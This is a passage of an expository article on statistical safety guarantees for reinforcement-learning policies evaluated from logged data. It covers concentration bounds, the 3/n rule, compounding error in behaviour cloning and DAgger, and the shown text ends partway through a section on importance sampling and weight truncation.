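# Statistical safety guarantees for policies learned from logged data

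## What would it mean to guarantee the safety of a policy that has never been run?

Hospitals, websites, insulin pumps and software agents all make repeated decisions and keep records of what happened. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies how to improve such decisions from experience. Often a decision rule, or policy, is already in use, and an algorithm uses its records to produce a new rule that nobody has tried. Off-policy evaluation uses the old rule's records to estimate how the new rule would perform. A statistical safety guarantee goes further and gives an upper limit on how often the new rule will cause harm, with a stated chance that the limit is wrong.

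People want such a guarantee because trying out a bad policy can do harm. Thomas (2015), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of treating a sometimes fatal disease. Doctors already have a way of choosing treatments, and past cases might point to a better one, but a hospital would want good evidence before switching. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, make the same case for online advertising, where a bad policy loses money.

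### Policies, episodes and logs

A state is what the decision-maker needs to know at the moment of choosing, such as a patient's readings or a robot's position and speed. An action is one of the available choices. A policy π is a rule that gives the probability π(a|s) of choosing each action a in each state s. An episode is one complete run, such as one car journey or one patient's course of treatment, and the horizon T is the number of decisions in it.

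When T is 1, researchers call the problem a contextual bandit. For example, a user opens a film site, the policy recommends a film, and the user watches it or doesn't. The policy's choices don't affect which users arrive.

With more than one decision, today's action affects tomorrow's state. The usual model is a Markov decision process, in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current state and action. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, gives a small example with two states, hard ground and sand. An agent that tries to move gets from hard ground to sand 80% of the time and from sand to hard ground 60% of the time. An agent that stays put slips from hard ground into the sand 10% of the time, and if it is already on sand it remains there. Two policies on this same terrain can have very different state distributions (how often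 each policy, when run, is in each state). A policy that always moves spends about 43% of its time on hard ground in the long run, while one that always stays put eventually slips into the sand and never leaves.

The policy that produced the records is the behaviour policy, written b here, and the new policy whose safety is in question is the target policy, π. If τ stands for a whole episode, the probability that π produces it is

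$$\Pr_\pi(\tau) = p(s_1)\,\pi(a_1|s_1)\,p(s_2|s_1,a_1)\,\pi(a_2|s_2)\cdots p(s_T|s_{T-1},a_{T-1})\,\pi(a_T|s_T).$$

The factors written p belong to the world and the factors written π belong to the policy.

### Harm, and the form of the guarantee

The simplest way to score harm is to give an episode a 1 if something bad happened in it and a 0 otherwise. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues pointed out in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019) that this only requires the user to recognise bad behaviour on sight, not to know how likely any policy is to produce it. A graded score works too, as long as it has a known maximum, since dividing by the maximum puts it on a scale from 0 to 1. In their insulin experiments, an episode is one simulated day, and the score measures how prevalent low blood sugar was, with especially large penalties for dangerously low levels.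 The harm rate R(π) is the average score over the episodes that π would produce.

Some harms don't fit this scheme. In *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, Jin and Egami (2026) study one-decision problems in which harm means that treatment leaves a person worse off than they would have been without it. They study this harm because averages can hide it. A treatment that helps 60% of a group and hurts the other 40% by the same amount looks good on average. But nobody ever observes the same person both treated and untreated, so records can't show this harm directly, as they can a crash or a hypoglycaemic episode. Jin and Egami therefore have to use observable proxies.

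With harm scored per episode, the guarantee takes this form: with probability at least 1−δ over the data, the target policy's harm rate is at most α. The tolerance α is the highest acceptable rate of harm, and the error probability δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee is wrong. As a formula, with D for the logged data,

$$\Pr_D\big[R(\pi) \le \alpha\big] \ge 1-\delta.$$

The randomness in this guarantee comes from D, the set of episodes that happened to be logged. Anything computed from D is also random, including π if it was learned from D, since other logs would have led to another policy. The true harm rate of any given policy is fixed but unknown. A guarantee with δ = 5% therefore means that if many teams each collected their own logs and followed the same procedure, at most about one in twenty would approve a policy whose harm rate is above α. It does not mean that a particular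 approved policy has a 95% chance of being safe, or that 95% of episodes will go well.

A procedure may also decline to approve any policy. The algorithms in the 2019 work return "no solution found" when the evidence is too thin, and this does not count as an error. If every policy a company submits for testing is too harmful, a valid procedure with δ = 5% therefore meets its guarantee as long as it approves at most one in twenty of them on average, even though every approval is wrong.

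Some guarantees in the literature look similar but are weaker. In *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning*, Guo, Prinster and colleagues (2026) distinguish the high-probability form above from a guarantee that holds only on average over the data, where the expected harm rate of the learned policy is at most α. Jin and Egami's guarantee is of the average kind, because its probability is taken over both the data and the new person. Suppose α = 1% and a learning procedure returns a harmless policy for nine sets of logs out of ten, but for the tenth returns a policy that does harm in 10% of episodes. The average harm rate is 1%, so the procedure meets the average guarantee. It fails the high-probability guarantee at δ = 5%, because one team in ten gets a policy with a harm rate far above α.

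The high-probability form does not limit how much harm the policy does when the guarantee fails. The harm rate could then be as high as 100%, so the guarantee implies only that the average harm rate is at most α + δ. With α set at 0.1% and δ at the customary 5%, the average could still be about 5.1%, far above α.

One option is to set α relative to the policy already in use. Thomas (2015) calls a learning method safe if, with high confidence, every change it makes to the policy is an improvement. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) instead starts from a fixed α and assumes that some existing policy meets it. This assumption is mild because we can set α loosely where little is known, though a looser α gives a weaker guarantee.

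### The easy case: a policy tested on itself

Suppose an engineer fixes a policy in advance, runs it for 10,000 independent episodes, and sees no harm. How high could its harm rate still be?

The standard tool is an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963. It is a concentration inequality, meaning a theorem that bounds how far a sample average can lie from the true average, with a stated probability. MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality* gives it for sums of independent variables, each confined to a known range. For scores between 0 and 1 it implies that the chance of the observed average falling short of its expected value by ε or more is at most exp(−2nε²), where n is the number of episodes. Setting that chance equal to δ and solving for ε gives, with probability at least 1−δ,

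$$R(\pi) \le \hat{R} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where R̂ is the average harm observed. With R̂ = 0, n = 10,000 and δ = 5%, the right-hand side is about 1.2%.

That is a weak result for 10,000 clean runs, and for yes-or-no harms an exact calculation does much better. If the true harm rate were p, the chance of n clean episodes would be (1−p)ⁿ. The largest p for which this chance is at least 5% is almost exactly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is very nearly 3. For 10,000 episodes that is 0.03%, about a fortieth of Hoeffding's figure. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the 3/n rule to surgeons who were reporting complication rates of zero, as a reminder that complications could still occur. A surgeon with 100 clean operations can rule out only complication rates above about 3%.

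Hoeffding's inequality is looser because it has to hold for all scores between 0 and 1, including ones that vary between the two extremes, so it does not tighten when harm is rare. Its margin also shrinks more slowly as data is added. Halving it takes four times as many episodes, while halving 3/n takes twice as many. However, Hoeffding's inequality covers graded costs, which the 3/n calculation does not.

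*Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) names safety before deployment as an important motive for off-policy evaluation, but says that strict confidence intervals are usually too pessimistic in practice and that people use normal approximations (error bars based on a bell curve) instead. These approximations can be very inaccurate when harms are rare. After 10,000 episodes without harm, the sample variance is zero, so the error bar has zero width and the upper limit on the harm rate is 0%, which no finite amount of testing could justify.

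### The same proof with a different policy

Now let the behaviour policy b produce the 10,000 episodes, and ask about the target policy π.

Most of the proof survives. The scores still lie between 0 and 1, and the episodes are still independent. Hoeffding's inequality still applies, and still limits how far the observed average can fall below its expected value. The trouble is what that expected value is. When π produced the episodes, each score had expected value R(π), the number in question. Now each has expected value R(b). The engineer ends up with a perfectly valid bound on the harm rate of the old policy, and the step that fails is the one that puts R(π) in its place. What the proof leaves out is the difference

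$$R(\pi) - R(b) = \sum_\tau \big[\Pr_\pi(\tau) - \Pr_b(\tau)\big]\,h(\tau),$$

where h(τ) is the harm score of episode τ. The number of episodes n appears nowhere in it, so collecting more logs does nothing to shrink it.

For example, a controller might choose between "fast" and "slow" T times per episode. In every state, the behaviour policy picks "fast" with probability 0.5 and the target policy picks it with probability 0.6. When T = 1, this change is minor. No action becomes more than 1.2 times as likely, so the target policy's harm rate can be at most 1.2 times the behaviour policy's.

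The result is different when T = 50. Suppose the machine overheats whenever the controller picks "fast" at least 40 times out of 50, and that this is the only harm. Under the behaviour policy, that happens in about one episode in 84,000, so there is an 89% chance that 10,000 logged episodes contain no overheating. If they contain none, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of 0.03% on the overheating rate, which is correct for the behaviour policy. But the target policy overheats the machine in about 0.22% of episodes, or one in 455, which is seven times the limit and more than 180 times the behaviour policy's rate.

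The error can also go in the other direction. If the danger were picking "slow" at least 40 times, the logs would look equally clean, and the target policy would cause harm in fewer than one episode in a hundred million. A count of harms in the logs cannot distinguish these two situations. The logs also record which actions the controller took, so an analyst can give each episode an importance weight based on how much more likely the target policy was than the controller to produce it. But weights only help with episodes in the logs, which probably don't include the dangerous ones here.

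### When the world changes too

So far only the policy has changed. The machine behaves as it did before, and the definition of "fast" is the same. In the formula for the probability of an episode, replacing b with π changes the policy's factors but not the environment's. This change is fairly easy to handle, because an engineer who has both policies can compute exactly how their action probabilities differ.

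A change in the world alters the other factors. New patients may arrive with different conditions (a different p(s₁)), or the same steering command may have a different effect on an icy road (a different p(s′|s,a)). Usually nobody knows these probabilities, before or after the change. Thomas (2015) gives two examples that his guarantees do not cover: a robot whose joints have worn since it produced the data, and bacteria that have become resistant to a drug that worked well in the old records. He accepts this limitation, arguing that past data cannot inform future decisions unless the future resembles the past in some way.

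Shimizu, Narita and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity*, make the same point about recommendation systems. The usual methods estimate how a new policy would have done in the past. People then use these estimates as forecasts, which is valid only if users and their responses stay the same. Listeners to a music service, for example, want different songs at the weekend. Shimizu and colleagues partly address this by relying on past dates that share a feature with the future date, such as the day of the week, and using a fitted model for whatever the feature doesn't explain. Their method cannot account for a change with no precedent in the logs, except to the extent that the fitted model happens to predict it.

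Moving a policy to a new population raises the same issue as running it at a later time. In *Optimal Policy Adaptation Under Covariate Shift*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) assume full records from one population but only people's characteristics from another. If the populations differ only in their mix of people, these data are enough to estimate how a policy would perform in the new one. If people with the same characteristics also respond differently there, they offer a sensitivity analysis to examine how such differences would affect the learned policy's performance.

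The two kinds of change can happen together. A treatment policy that prescribes an antibiotic more often than doctors used to may speed up resistance to it, which would make the drug less effective for later patients. A guarantee that treats each patient as an independent draw from a fixed distribution does not cover this, even if it fully accounts for the change of policy within each episode.

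## Why does low error on the logged data say so little about how the policy will behave?

The simplest way to learn a policy from logs is to copy the one that produced them. A carmaker might record good drivers and train a model to predict what they do in each situation. Researchers call this behaviour cloning and call the behaviour policy the expert, however good or bad it is. A perfect copy would have the expert's harm rate, so a bound proved on the logs would carry over unchanged. But real copies make mistakes, and one that makes very few on the logs can still behave quite differently from the expert once someone runs it.

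### What the training data do guarantee

Suppose that the learning algorithm chooses from a finite set of policies Π, and that the expert always takes the same action in the same state. The algorithm gets n of the expert's decisions, one from a random step of each of n episodes, and finds a policy that agrees with all of them. How often might that policy disagree with the expert on fresh data?

A policy that disagrees with the expert in a share ε of cases has a chance of (1−ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn), of matching all n decisions by luck. There are |Π| policies that might get lucky, so the chance that any policy this bad does so is at most |Π|e^(−εn). Setting that equal to δ gives, with probability at least 1−δ,

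$$\Pr_{s\sim d_b}\big[\hat\pi(s)\neq b(s)\big]\;\le\;\frac{\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

where π̂ is the copy and d_b is the expert's state distribution. With a million candidate policies and δ = 5%, about 16,800 decisions bring the error down to 0.1%. Widening the search is cheap: a billion candidates need only about 23,700.

This bound is valid even though the algorithm picked its policy by looking at the data, because it covers every policy in Π at once. Its weakness is that the states come from d_b, so the 0.1% is an average over situations that the expert gets into. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, pointed out that people usually treat imitation as ordinary supervised learning, where training and test data come from the same distribution. That assumption fails here because the policy's own actions influence which states it meets later. A driving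 model that has drifted onto the verge is in a state that careful drivers never recorded, and it could do the wrong thing there every time without adding to the 0.1%.

### How one wrong action becomes many

Ross and Bagnell showed that the resulting cost can grow with the square of the horizon. To see why, suppose each step costs between 0 and 1. Let J be the expected total cost of an episode, and let ε be the copy's error rate per step on states the expert visits. Over an expert's episode of T steps, the copy would disagree with the expert Tε times on average, so the chance that it disagrees at least once is at most Tε.

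Now imagine running the expert and the copy side by side, from the same start and with the same luck. Until the first disagreement they take the same actions, visit the same states and pay the same costs. After it the copy could be anywhere, and at worst it pays 1 for every remaining step, which is at most T in total. Therefore

$$J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;J(b) + T\varepsilon\cdot T \;=\; J(b)+T^2\varepsilon.$$

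One factor of T counts the opportunities to slip, and the other counts the steps that a slip can ruin.

No general argument can give a much better bound. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, report an example from the 2010 paper in which the copy's cost is (1−εT)J(b) + T²ε. Janson's lecture slides, *Imitation Learning & Behavioral Cloning* (2024), work through a three-state problem of the same form. The expert starts in state 0, moves to state 1 and stays there, earning 1 per step. With probability Tε, the copy makes a wrong first move and lands in state 2, where it earns nothing for the rest of the episode. It can err only on that move, so its average error over the T steps is exactly ε, but its expected loss is Tε(T−1).

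With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, one episode in ten goes wrong, and the copy loses on average 9.9 of the expert's 99 points. The copy also takes the wrong action in state 2, but the measured error does not include this because the expert never visits that state.

Janson's example packs all of the error into the first step. Suppose instead that the copy has the same small chance ε of slipping at every step, and that it never recovers from a slip. Step t is then bad if the copy has slipped by that point, which has probability 1−(1−ε)^t. With the same T and ε, the expected number of bad steps per episode is

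$$\sum_{t=1}^{100}\big(1-0.999^t\big)\approx 4.9.$$

Low error on the logged data says little about how a policy will behave because one mistake can affect every later step. If a policy trained to copy the logged actions has a 0.1% chance of making its first mistake at each step and never recovers from it, the mistake affects about 4.9 of 100 steps on average, compared with 0.1 if each mistake affected only its own step. Over 1,000 steps, the average rises to about 368, compared with 1 without compounding.

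Accidental recoveries don't reduce the number of mistakes much. Ross and colleagues quote a formula from Kääriäinen (2006) for a sequence-prediction problem. The formula matches a process in which every slip flips the output between right and wrong, so a second slip undoes the first. With the same numbers, it gives about 4.7 mistakes.

The harm rate R counts a harmful episode only once, however many of its steps go badly, so the side-by-side argument gives R(π̂) ≤ R(b) + Tε, with only one factor of T. This bound is still weak, because an error of 0.1% per step allows the harm rate to rise by up to 10 percentage points over 100 steps. Over 1,000 steps, the bound is at least 100% and therefore rules nothing out.

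*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) describes how errors compound in self-driving. Drivers who are braking usually keep braking, so a model that is given the previous action can achieve very low error on the logs by repeating it. When that model drives the car, one mistaken press of the brake becomes an input to its next decision, and the car keeps braking.

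Copying the expert still often works. If Π contains the expert, more data can drive ε towards zero. Spencer and colleagues found that the benchmarks then in common use were of this kind, and that plain behaviour cloning gave excellent results on them. The worst case arises only when Π does not contain the expert and the learned policy reaches states that the expert never visits. A loss of order T²ε is then unavoidable unless the expert can give further advice.

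Spencer and colleagues also analyse an intermediate case, in which the copy visits no state more than C times as often as the expert does. The loss is then at most TCuε, where u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the loss if the expert takes over straight afterwards. With C = 5 and u = 1, the bound for the example above falls from 10 to 0.5. But C depends on which states the copy visits, and nobody has observed that yet.

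### Asking the expert about the copy's own mistakes

Ross and colleagues' remedy is an algorithm called DAgger (dataset aggregation). It trains a first copy on the expert's episodes in the usual way. It then runs the copy, records the states the copy reaches, and asks the expert what to do in each. It adds the answers to the dataset, trains a new copy on everything collected so far, and repeats the cycle.

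The error rate ε now refers to states that the copy itself visits, and the bound becomes J(π̂) ≤ J(b) + uTε. If the expert could correct any mistake within a few steps, u is small and the loss grows only in proportion to T. If a single mistake is fatal, u can be as large as T, and the bound is quadratic in T again. So even when ε is measured on the states the copy visits, a low error rate per step can lead to large losses if mistakes are irreversible, which is often when people most want a safety guarantee.

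Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game, Super Tux Kart, using a track that floats in space so that the kart can fall off. A human supplied the correct steering. Behaviour cloning did not improve with more laps, because the laps were nearly identical and contained hardly any recoveries. DAgger added one lap of about 1,000 data points per round, and after 15 rounds the kart never fell off.

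In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped over obstacles from some distance away. A policy trained only to copy it therefore never learned what to do when it was right up against an obstacle, and it often got stuck there. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) explains the advantage of interactive methods in the same way. With these methods, the learner trains on the states its own actions lead to, so it can learn to recover.

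The gain was smaller in a handwriting task, where the program reads a word letter by letter and uses its guess at the previous letter as one of its inputs. DAgger raised accuracy from 83.6% to 85.5%. Most of the program's input is the image of the current letter, which earlier mistakes cannot change.

DAgger doesn't help someone who needs a guarantee before the policy has run, because it works by running unfinished policies and letting them make mistakes. That is acceptable in a racing game, where a fallen kart can be put back on the track, but in a hospital a mistake can permanently harm a patient.

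### Copying whole episodes

The T²ε bound ignores how the algorithm achieved its per-step error. Logs usually contain whole episodes, and agreement over a whole episode is much stronger evidence than agreement on isolated decisions. Suppose the algorithm finds a policy that matches the expert at every step of n recorded episodes. The earlier argument about luck also applies to whole episodes, so with probability at least 1−δ, the policy departs from the expert in at most a fraction ln(|Π|/δ)/n of episodes. With a million candidate policies, 16,800 episodes bring the bound on the chance of any departure in an episode down to 0.1%, whether an episode has 10 steps or 10,000.

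This requires an expert with no randomness, since otherwise no copy could match every action. Dylan Foster, Adam Block and Dipendra Misra published a more general result in 2024, which *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) discusses. They showed that a long horizon may not harm imitation at all when the copy is trained with log loss, a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability that the copy gave to the expert's action.

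The reason lies in the formula for the probability of an episode, where the factors that belong to the world are the same for every policy. The policy with the lowest total log loss is therefore the one under which the logged episodes, taken whole, are most probable. If Π contains the expert (the assumption that researchers call realisability), standard theory for this kind of fitting gives, with probability at least 1−δ,

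$$\sum_\tau\Big(\sqrt{\Pr_{\hat\pi}(\tau)}-\sqrt{\Pr_b(\tau)}\Big)^2\;\le\;\frac{2\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

The left-hand side is the squared Hellinger distance, which measures how different two distributions are. The horizon T does not appear on the right-hand side. The total cost of an episode can still grow with T because more can be lost in a longer episode, but the bound has one fewer factor of T.

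Foster, Block and Misra's concern was total cost. What follows for the probability of any harm in an episode is an inference from this type of bound, and their theorem does not state it. Sorting episodes into harmful and harmless cannot increase the Hellinger distance, so

$$\sqrt{R(\hat\pi)}\;\le\;\sqrt{R(b)}+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

If 10,000 logged episodes contain no harm, the 3/n rule limits the expert's harm rate to 0.03%. With a million candidate policies, the copy's harm rate is at most about 0.57%, for any horizon. Each of these two bounds has a 5% chance of being wrong, so the chance that at least one is wrong is up to 10%. Testing the copy itself would give a far lower limit, but the 0.57% guarantee doesn't require running it.

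The bound assumes realisability, which usually fails when the copy lacks some information the expert used, such as a doctor's impression of how ill a patient looked. The bound also loosens as Π grows. A small neural network with 1,000 parameters of 16 bits each has ln|Π| of about 11,000, and by this count, reducing the second term to a harm rate of 1% would take 2.2 million episodes. For larger networks, the bound is vacuous unless someone finds a better way to measure their effective size.

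The guarantee also covers only policies that closely imitate the behaviour policy. The controller that picks "fast" 60% of the time, where its behaviour policy does so 50% of the time, has a squared Hellinger distance of about 0.45 from that policy over 50 steps, so log-loss training on 10,000 episodes would almost certainly not select it. A policy that is better than the expert has to differ from the expert, and how much it can differ before a guarantee fails is a separate problem.

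### When actions are continuous

Simchowitz and colleagues' own result is much less encouraging, even though it concerns systems that seem ideal for a slightly inaccurate copy of the expert. Actions in these systems are continuous quantities, such as steering angles or motor forces. The systems are also stable in a strong sense, meaning that the effect of a small push dies away exponentially, both when the controller does nothing and when the expert is in charge.

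In one constructed family of systems, a learned policy can have low error on the logged data and much larger error at run time. An algorithm can reduce its error on the expert's states to some small εₙ, which shrinks as the number of demonstrations n grows. But for any algorithm that returns smooth, deterministic policies, some system in the family makes the run-time error at least of order 1.05^T·εₙ, where T is the number of steps, up to a cap that depends on how smooth the policy is. The factor 1.05^T is about 130 for 100 steps and about 17,000 for 200. Adding the same random noise in every state doesn't help. The result also covers offline reinforcement learning, which has access to the costs as well, so a cleverer use of the logs doesn't help either.

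In one setting of their construction, the expert keeps a deviation x at exactly zero, so the logs contain no examples of the expert responding to a nonzero x. Suppose the learned policy responds by adding ax to its action. In one possible world, the deviation then changes at each step from x to (1.5 + a)x. In another, it changes to (−0.875 + a)x. For the deviation to shrink, a must lie between −2.5 and −0.5 in the first world and between −0.125 and 1.875 in the second. No value of a works in both worlds, and the two worlds produce identical logs. The best compromise lets the deviation grow by about 19% per step in either world.

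Doing nothing would be safe in both worlds. In the first, a second variable damps x. The expert's recorded actions happen to cancel that damping, which does no harm while x is zero, and a policy that copies them accurately cancels it too. Simchowitz and colleagues simulated a system of this kind and found that the cloned policy's performance when run got worse during training while its error on held-out expert data fell. Random actions did better than every learned policy they tried.

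The log-loss result still holds because it, like the T²ε bound, requires a copy that usually picks exactly the same action as the expert. A good copy can do that when there are only a few possible actions. But when the action is a steering angle, a copy might output 10.01 degrees where the expert chose 10.00, and it may be slightly off at every step. Simchowitz and colleagues prove, in a simple case, that an algorithm given n exact samples of a function with limited slope can learn the function to within about 1/n but has zero chance of getting a new value exactly right. The error rate ε is then 100%, so the T²ε bound is true but useless. Rounding angles to the nearest degree would make the set of actions finite, but the rounding errors can themselves compound exponentially.

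The lower bound assumes that the policy is smooth, uses only the current state, and has the same noise everywhere. Some popular robotics techniques break one or more of these conditions. With action chunking, for example, the policy chooses several actions at once and carries them out without observing the state in between. During each chunk, feedback from the policy can't amplify an error, so the system's own stability has time to damp it. In the simulations, chunked policies avoided the exponential growth in error.

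Diffusion policies, which generate actions by gradually refining random noise, also did better than plain cloning, and chunking improved them further. Their randomness can differ from state to state. Simchowitz and colleagues use a toy problem to show why this might help. In it, the copied policy has no information about whether pushing left or right will cancel a deviation. If it picks a direction at random at each step, it has a 50% chance of cancelling the deviation each time, and once the deviation is zero it stays zero. The few runs with a long streak of wrong picks end up with very large deviations. Random picking can lower the average cost, but it may not improve safety, since it replaces common moderate errors with rare extreme ones.

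Better data can also remove the problem. If the expert's states are spread out, for instance because noise disturbs the expert's actions, the logs include examples of the expert correcting small deviations. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that the loss of plain behaviour cloning then grows only in proportion to T, provided that the expert's corrections stabilise the system and the training error is small enough.

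If the system would be unstable on its own, chunking and randomness offer no general protection. For some such systems, the error can double at every step, no matter which algorithm is used or how complex the policy is. At that rate, an error of one part in a million grows to 100% in about 20 steps.

### Certifying the training data instead

In *Certified Safety Curation* (September 2026), Haroon and Fleming pursue an easier goal. They certify the data the policy learns from and say explicitly that they do not certify the policy.

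The method assumes a pool of logged episodes, some of which went over a cost budget, with no record of the costs. A person can say which of two short clips looks safer, and can occasionally judge whether a whole episode went over budget. The method learns a safety score for individual states from the clip comparisons, averages these scores over each episode, and clones a policy from the highest-scoring episodes. The guarantee concerns the choice of how many episodes to keep.

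For that step, the method draws 200 episodes at random from the pool and gets each one labeled as over budget or not. It starts with a strict selection, the top 15% of the pool, and tests the hypothesis that more than α = 25% of the selected episodes are unsafe. If the test rejects this hypothesis at δ = 10%, the method tries a somewhat larger selection, and it stops the first time a test fails to reject. About 30 of the 200 labeled episodes will be in the top 15%, so the first test rejects the hypothesis if roughly four or fewer of those are unsafe. If the first test fails to reject it, the method issues no certificate and returns a cautious selection marked as uncertified.

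The probability of certifying a selection that is more than 25% unsafe is at most 10%. Haroon and Fleming checked this by repeatedly redrawing the 200 labels, as well as smaller and larger samples, and the rate of false certificates never exceeded 7.8%. On a simulated walking robot called Ant, fewer than 1% of draws led to a certificate, but every certificate was wrong. This does not violate the guarantee, because refusals to certify do not count as errors.

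The full method was tested on 15 simulated robot tasks, with the simulator's own cost function in place of human judges. It issued a certificate for four tasks and withheld one for the other eleven. The cloned policies kept their average cost within budget on 12 of the 15 tasks. Eight of those 12 had no certificate, so the result is evidence that the selection method works but only weak evidence about the certificates. Cloning only the episodes that were truly within budget, which requires a label for every episode, also succeeded on 12 tasks.

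The share of unsafe data in the training set did not reliably predict whether the learned policy would be safe. For a swimming robot, the method returned an uncertified selection that was only 14.5% unsafe, under the 25% limit, but the resulting policy had an average cost of 59 against a budget of 20. Even a training set with no unsafe episodes gave a policy that cost 37 on that task. On Ant, the strictest selections were more than 25% unsafe, so the method correctly withheld certification, but the cloned policy had an average cost of only about 1 against the same budget.

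Haroon and Fleming ran the policies so that they could draw firm conclusions about them. They pooled the episodes from all 15 tasks and put the chance of going over budget at 22.4% for their method, compared with 62.7% for policies cloned from all of the data.

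## Can reweighting the logs give a valid bound on a new policy?

Importance sampling, the standard way to reweight logs, can give a valid bound on a new policy without running it. It weights each logged episode by how likely the new policy was to produce it, relative to the behaviour policy. The bound can therefore apply to a policy meant to outperform the behaviour policy, which a guarantee for close copies does not cover. The method requires logs with coverage and a record of the behaviour policy's action probabilities. The bound tends to weaken as episodes get longer, and it can become too weak to use.

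The bounds below assume that nobody used the same logs to choose the new policy. Doing so requires further corrections.

### Weighting whole episodes

The importance weight of an episode is its probability under the target policy divided by its probability under the behaviour policy. The factors that belong to the world appear in both probabilities, so they cancel:

$$w(\tau)=\frac{\Pr_\pi(\tau)}{\Pr_b(\tau)}=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi(a_t|s_t)}{b(a_t|s_t)}.$$

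An analyst therefore doesn't need to know how the world works, only how likely each policy was to take each recorded action. Multiplying each harm score by its weight gives the right answer on average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim b}\big[w(\tau)h(\tau)\big]=\sum_\tau \Pr_b(\tau)\,\frac{\Pr_\pi(\tau)}{\Pr_b(\tau)}\,h(\tau)=\sum_\tau \Pr_\pi(\tau)\,h(\tau)=R(\pi).$$

The cancellation in the middle requires coverage, which means that every episode π can produce has some chance of occurring under b. An estimate is unbiased if its average over all the logs b might have produced equals the true value.

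Reweighting repairs the faulty step in the earlier proof. The weighted scores have expected value R(π) rather than R(b), so a concentration inequality for their average gives a bound on R(π). The inequality is harder to apply, though, because the weighted scores no longer lie between 0 and 1.

The controller picks "fast" with probability 0.5 under the behaviour policy and 0.6 under the target policy, so each "fast" multiplies an episode's weight by 1.2 and each "slow" multiplies it by 0.8. An episode that overheats the machine contains at least 40 "fast" choices out of 50, so its weight is at least 158. With 10,000 logged episodes, there is an 89% chance that none overheats the machine, which makes the estimated rate zero. If even one does, the estimate is at least 1.6%. The true rate under the target policy is 0.22%, so the estimate is never close to it, even though it is unbiased.

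### How much data is left after weighting

A common measure of the loss is the effective sample size, the number of on-policy episodes that would be about as informative as the weighted logs. It is roughly n divided by the second moment of the weight, the average of w² under the behaviour policy. In the controller example, each decision multiplies the second moment by 0.5 × 1.2² + 0.5 × 0.8² = 1.04, so the second moment is 1.04^T.

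With T = 20, the second moment of the weights is about 2.2, and 100,000 logged episodes have an effective sample size of about 46,000. With T = 200, the second moment is about 2,550, and the effective sample size falls to about 39. A typical weight is then about 0.02 and the largest possible weight is about 7 × 10¹⁵, so a few episodes dominate the average.

The loss is much faster if the two policies are less alike. Suppose the behaviour policy chooses between two actions at random and the target policy always makes one particular choice. Any logged episode that departs from that choice has a weight of zero, so with 20 decisions only about one episode in a million has a nonzero weight. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) uses a case like this to show that the weighting can be the problem, since random logs of moderate size may contain enough information to evaluate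 any policy by other means.

The second moment can exaggerate the loss, because the few largest weights dominate it. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, proved that an accurate estimate takes roughly e^D episodes, where D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log w over the episodes that the target policy would produce:

$$D=\sum_\tau \Pr_\pi(\tau)\,\ln\frac{\Pr_\pi(\tau)}{\Pr_b(\tau)}.$$

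In the controller example, each decision adds about 0.020 to D. With T = 200, e^D is about 56, far below 2,550. However, the theorem allows for a factor of about 17 in either direction because log w varies so much between episodes. As *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) explains, e^D never exceeds the second moment but can be smaller by any factor. But both grow exponentially with the horizon, and with 1,000 decisions e^D is about 560 million.

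These figures are for estimates with a small absolute error, which is little use for rare harms because an estimate of zero also has one. For rare events, Chatterjee and Diaconis measure the divergence using only the episodes in which the event happens. In the overheating example with 50 decisions, this raises the required number of episodes from about 3 to about 87,000, which is close to the average number of logged episodes it takes to see the machine overheat once.

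*Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact condition for when such an estimate converges. The condition concerns how much a harmful episode, drawn at random from those the new policy would produce, would add to the estimated harm rate if it appeared in the logs. The estimate converges to the true rate if and only if that addition becomes negligible compared with the true rate. In 10,000 logs, one overheating episode adds at least seven times the true rate. Reducing that to a tenth of the true rate would take about 720,000 logs.

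An analyst also can't reliably tell from the logs whether there are too few of them. A common check is to estimate the variance of the weighted average from the logs and trust the average if that variance is small. Chatterjee and Diaconis showed that this check can pass long before the average is accurate, because the estimated variance is small until the logs include a large weight.

They propose checking the largest weight's share of the total instead, but also give a case where this fails. The logs draw evenly from N outcomes, and the target distribution puts about half of its probability on one of them. Until that outcome appears, every weight is exactly 0.5 and no episode stands out. The only warning is that the weights average 0.5 when they should average 1. If the missing outcome had 0.2% of the new policy's probability instead of half, the average would be about 0.998, which is too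 close to 1 to notice.

### Cutting off the long tail

Thomas and colleagues, in their work on high-confidence off-policy evaluation, got a usable bound despite the rare, enormous weights. They score each episode by its return, a measure of how well it went, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. For safety, the return can be 1 for a safe episode and 0 for a harmful one, so the average return is the probability that an episode is safe.

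They tested the method on a simplified version of mountain car, a standard problem in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. They logged 100,000 episodes of up to 20 decisions. The weighted returns averaged 0.191 and the largest was about 316, but the largest possible was about 10^9.4. Hoeffding's margin is proportional to the largest possible value, so it was in the millions.

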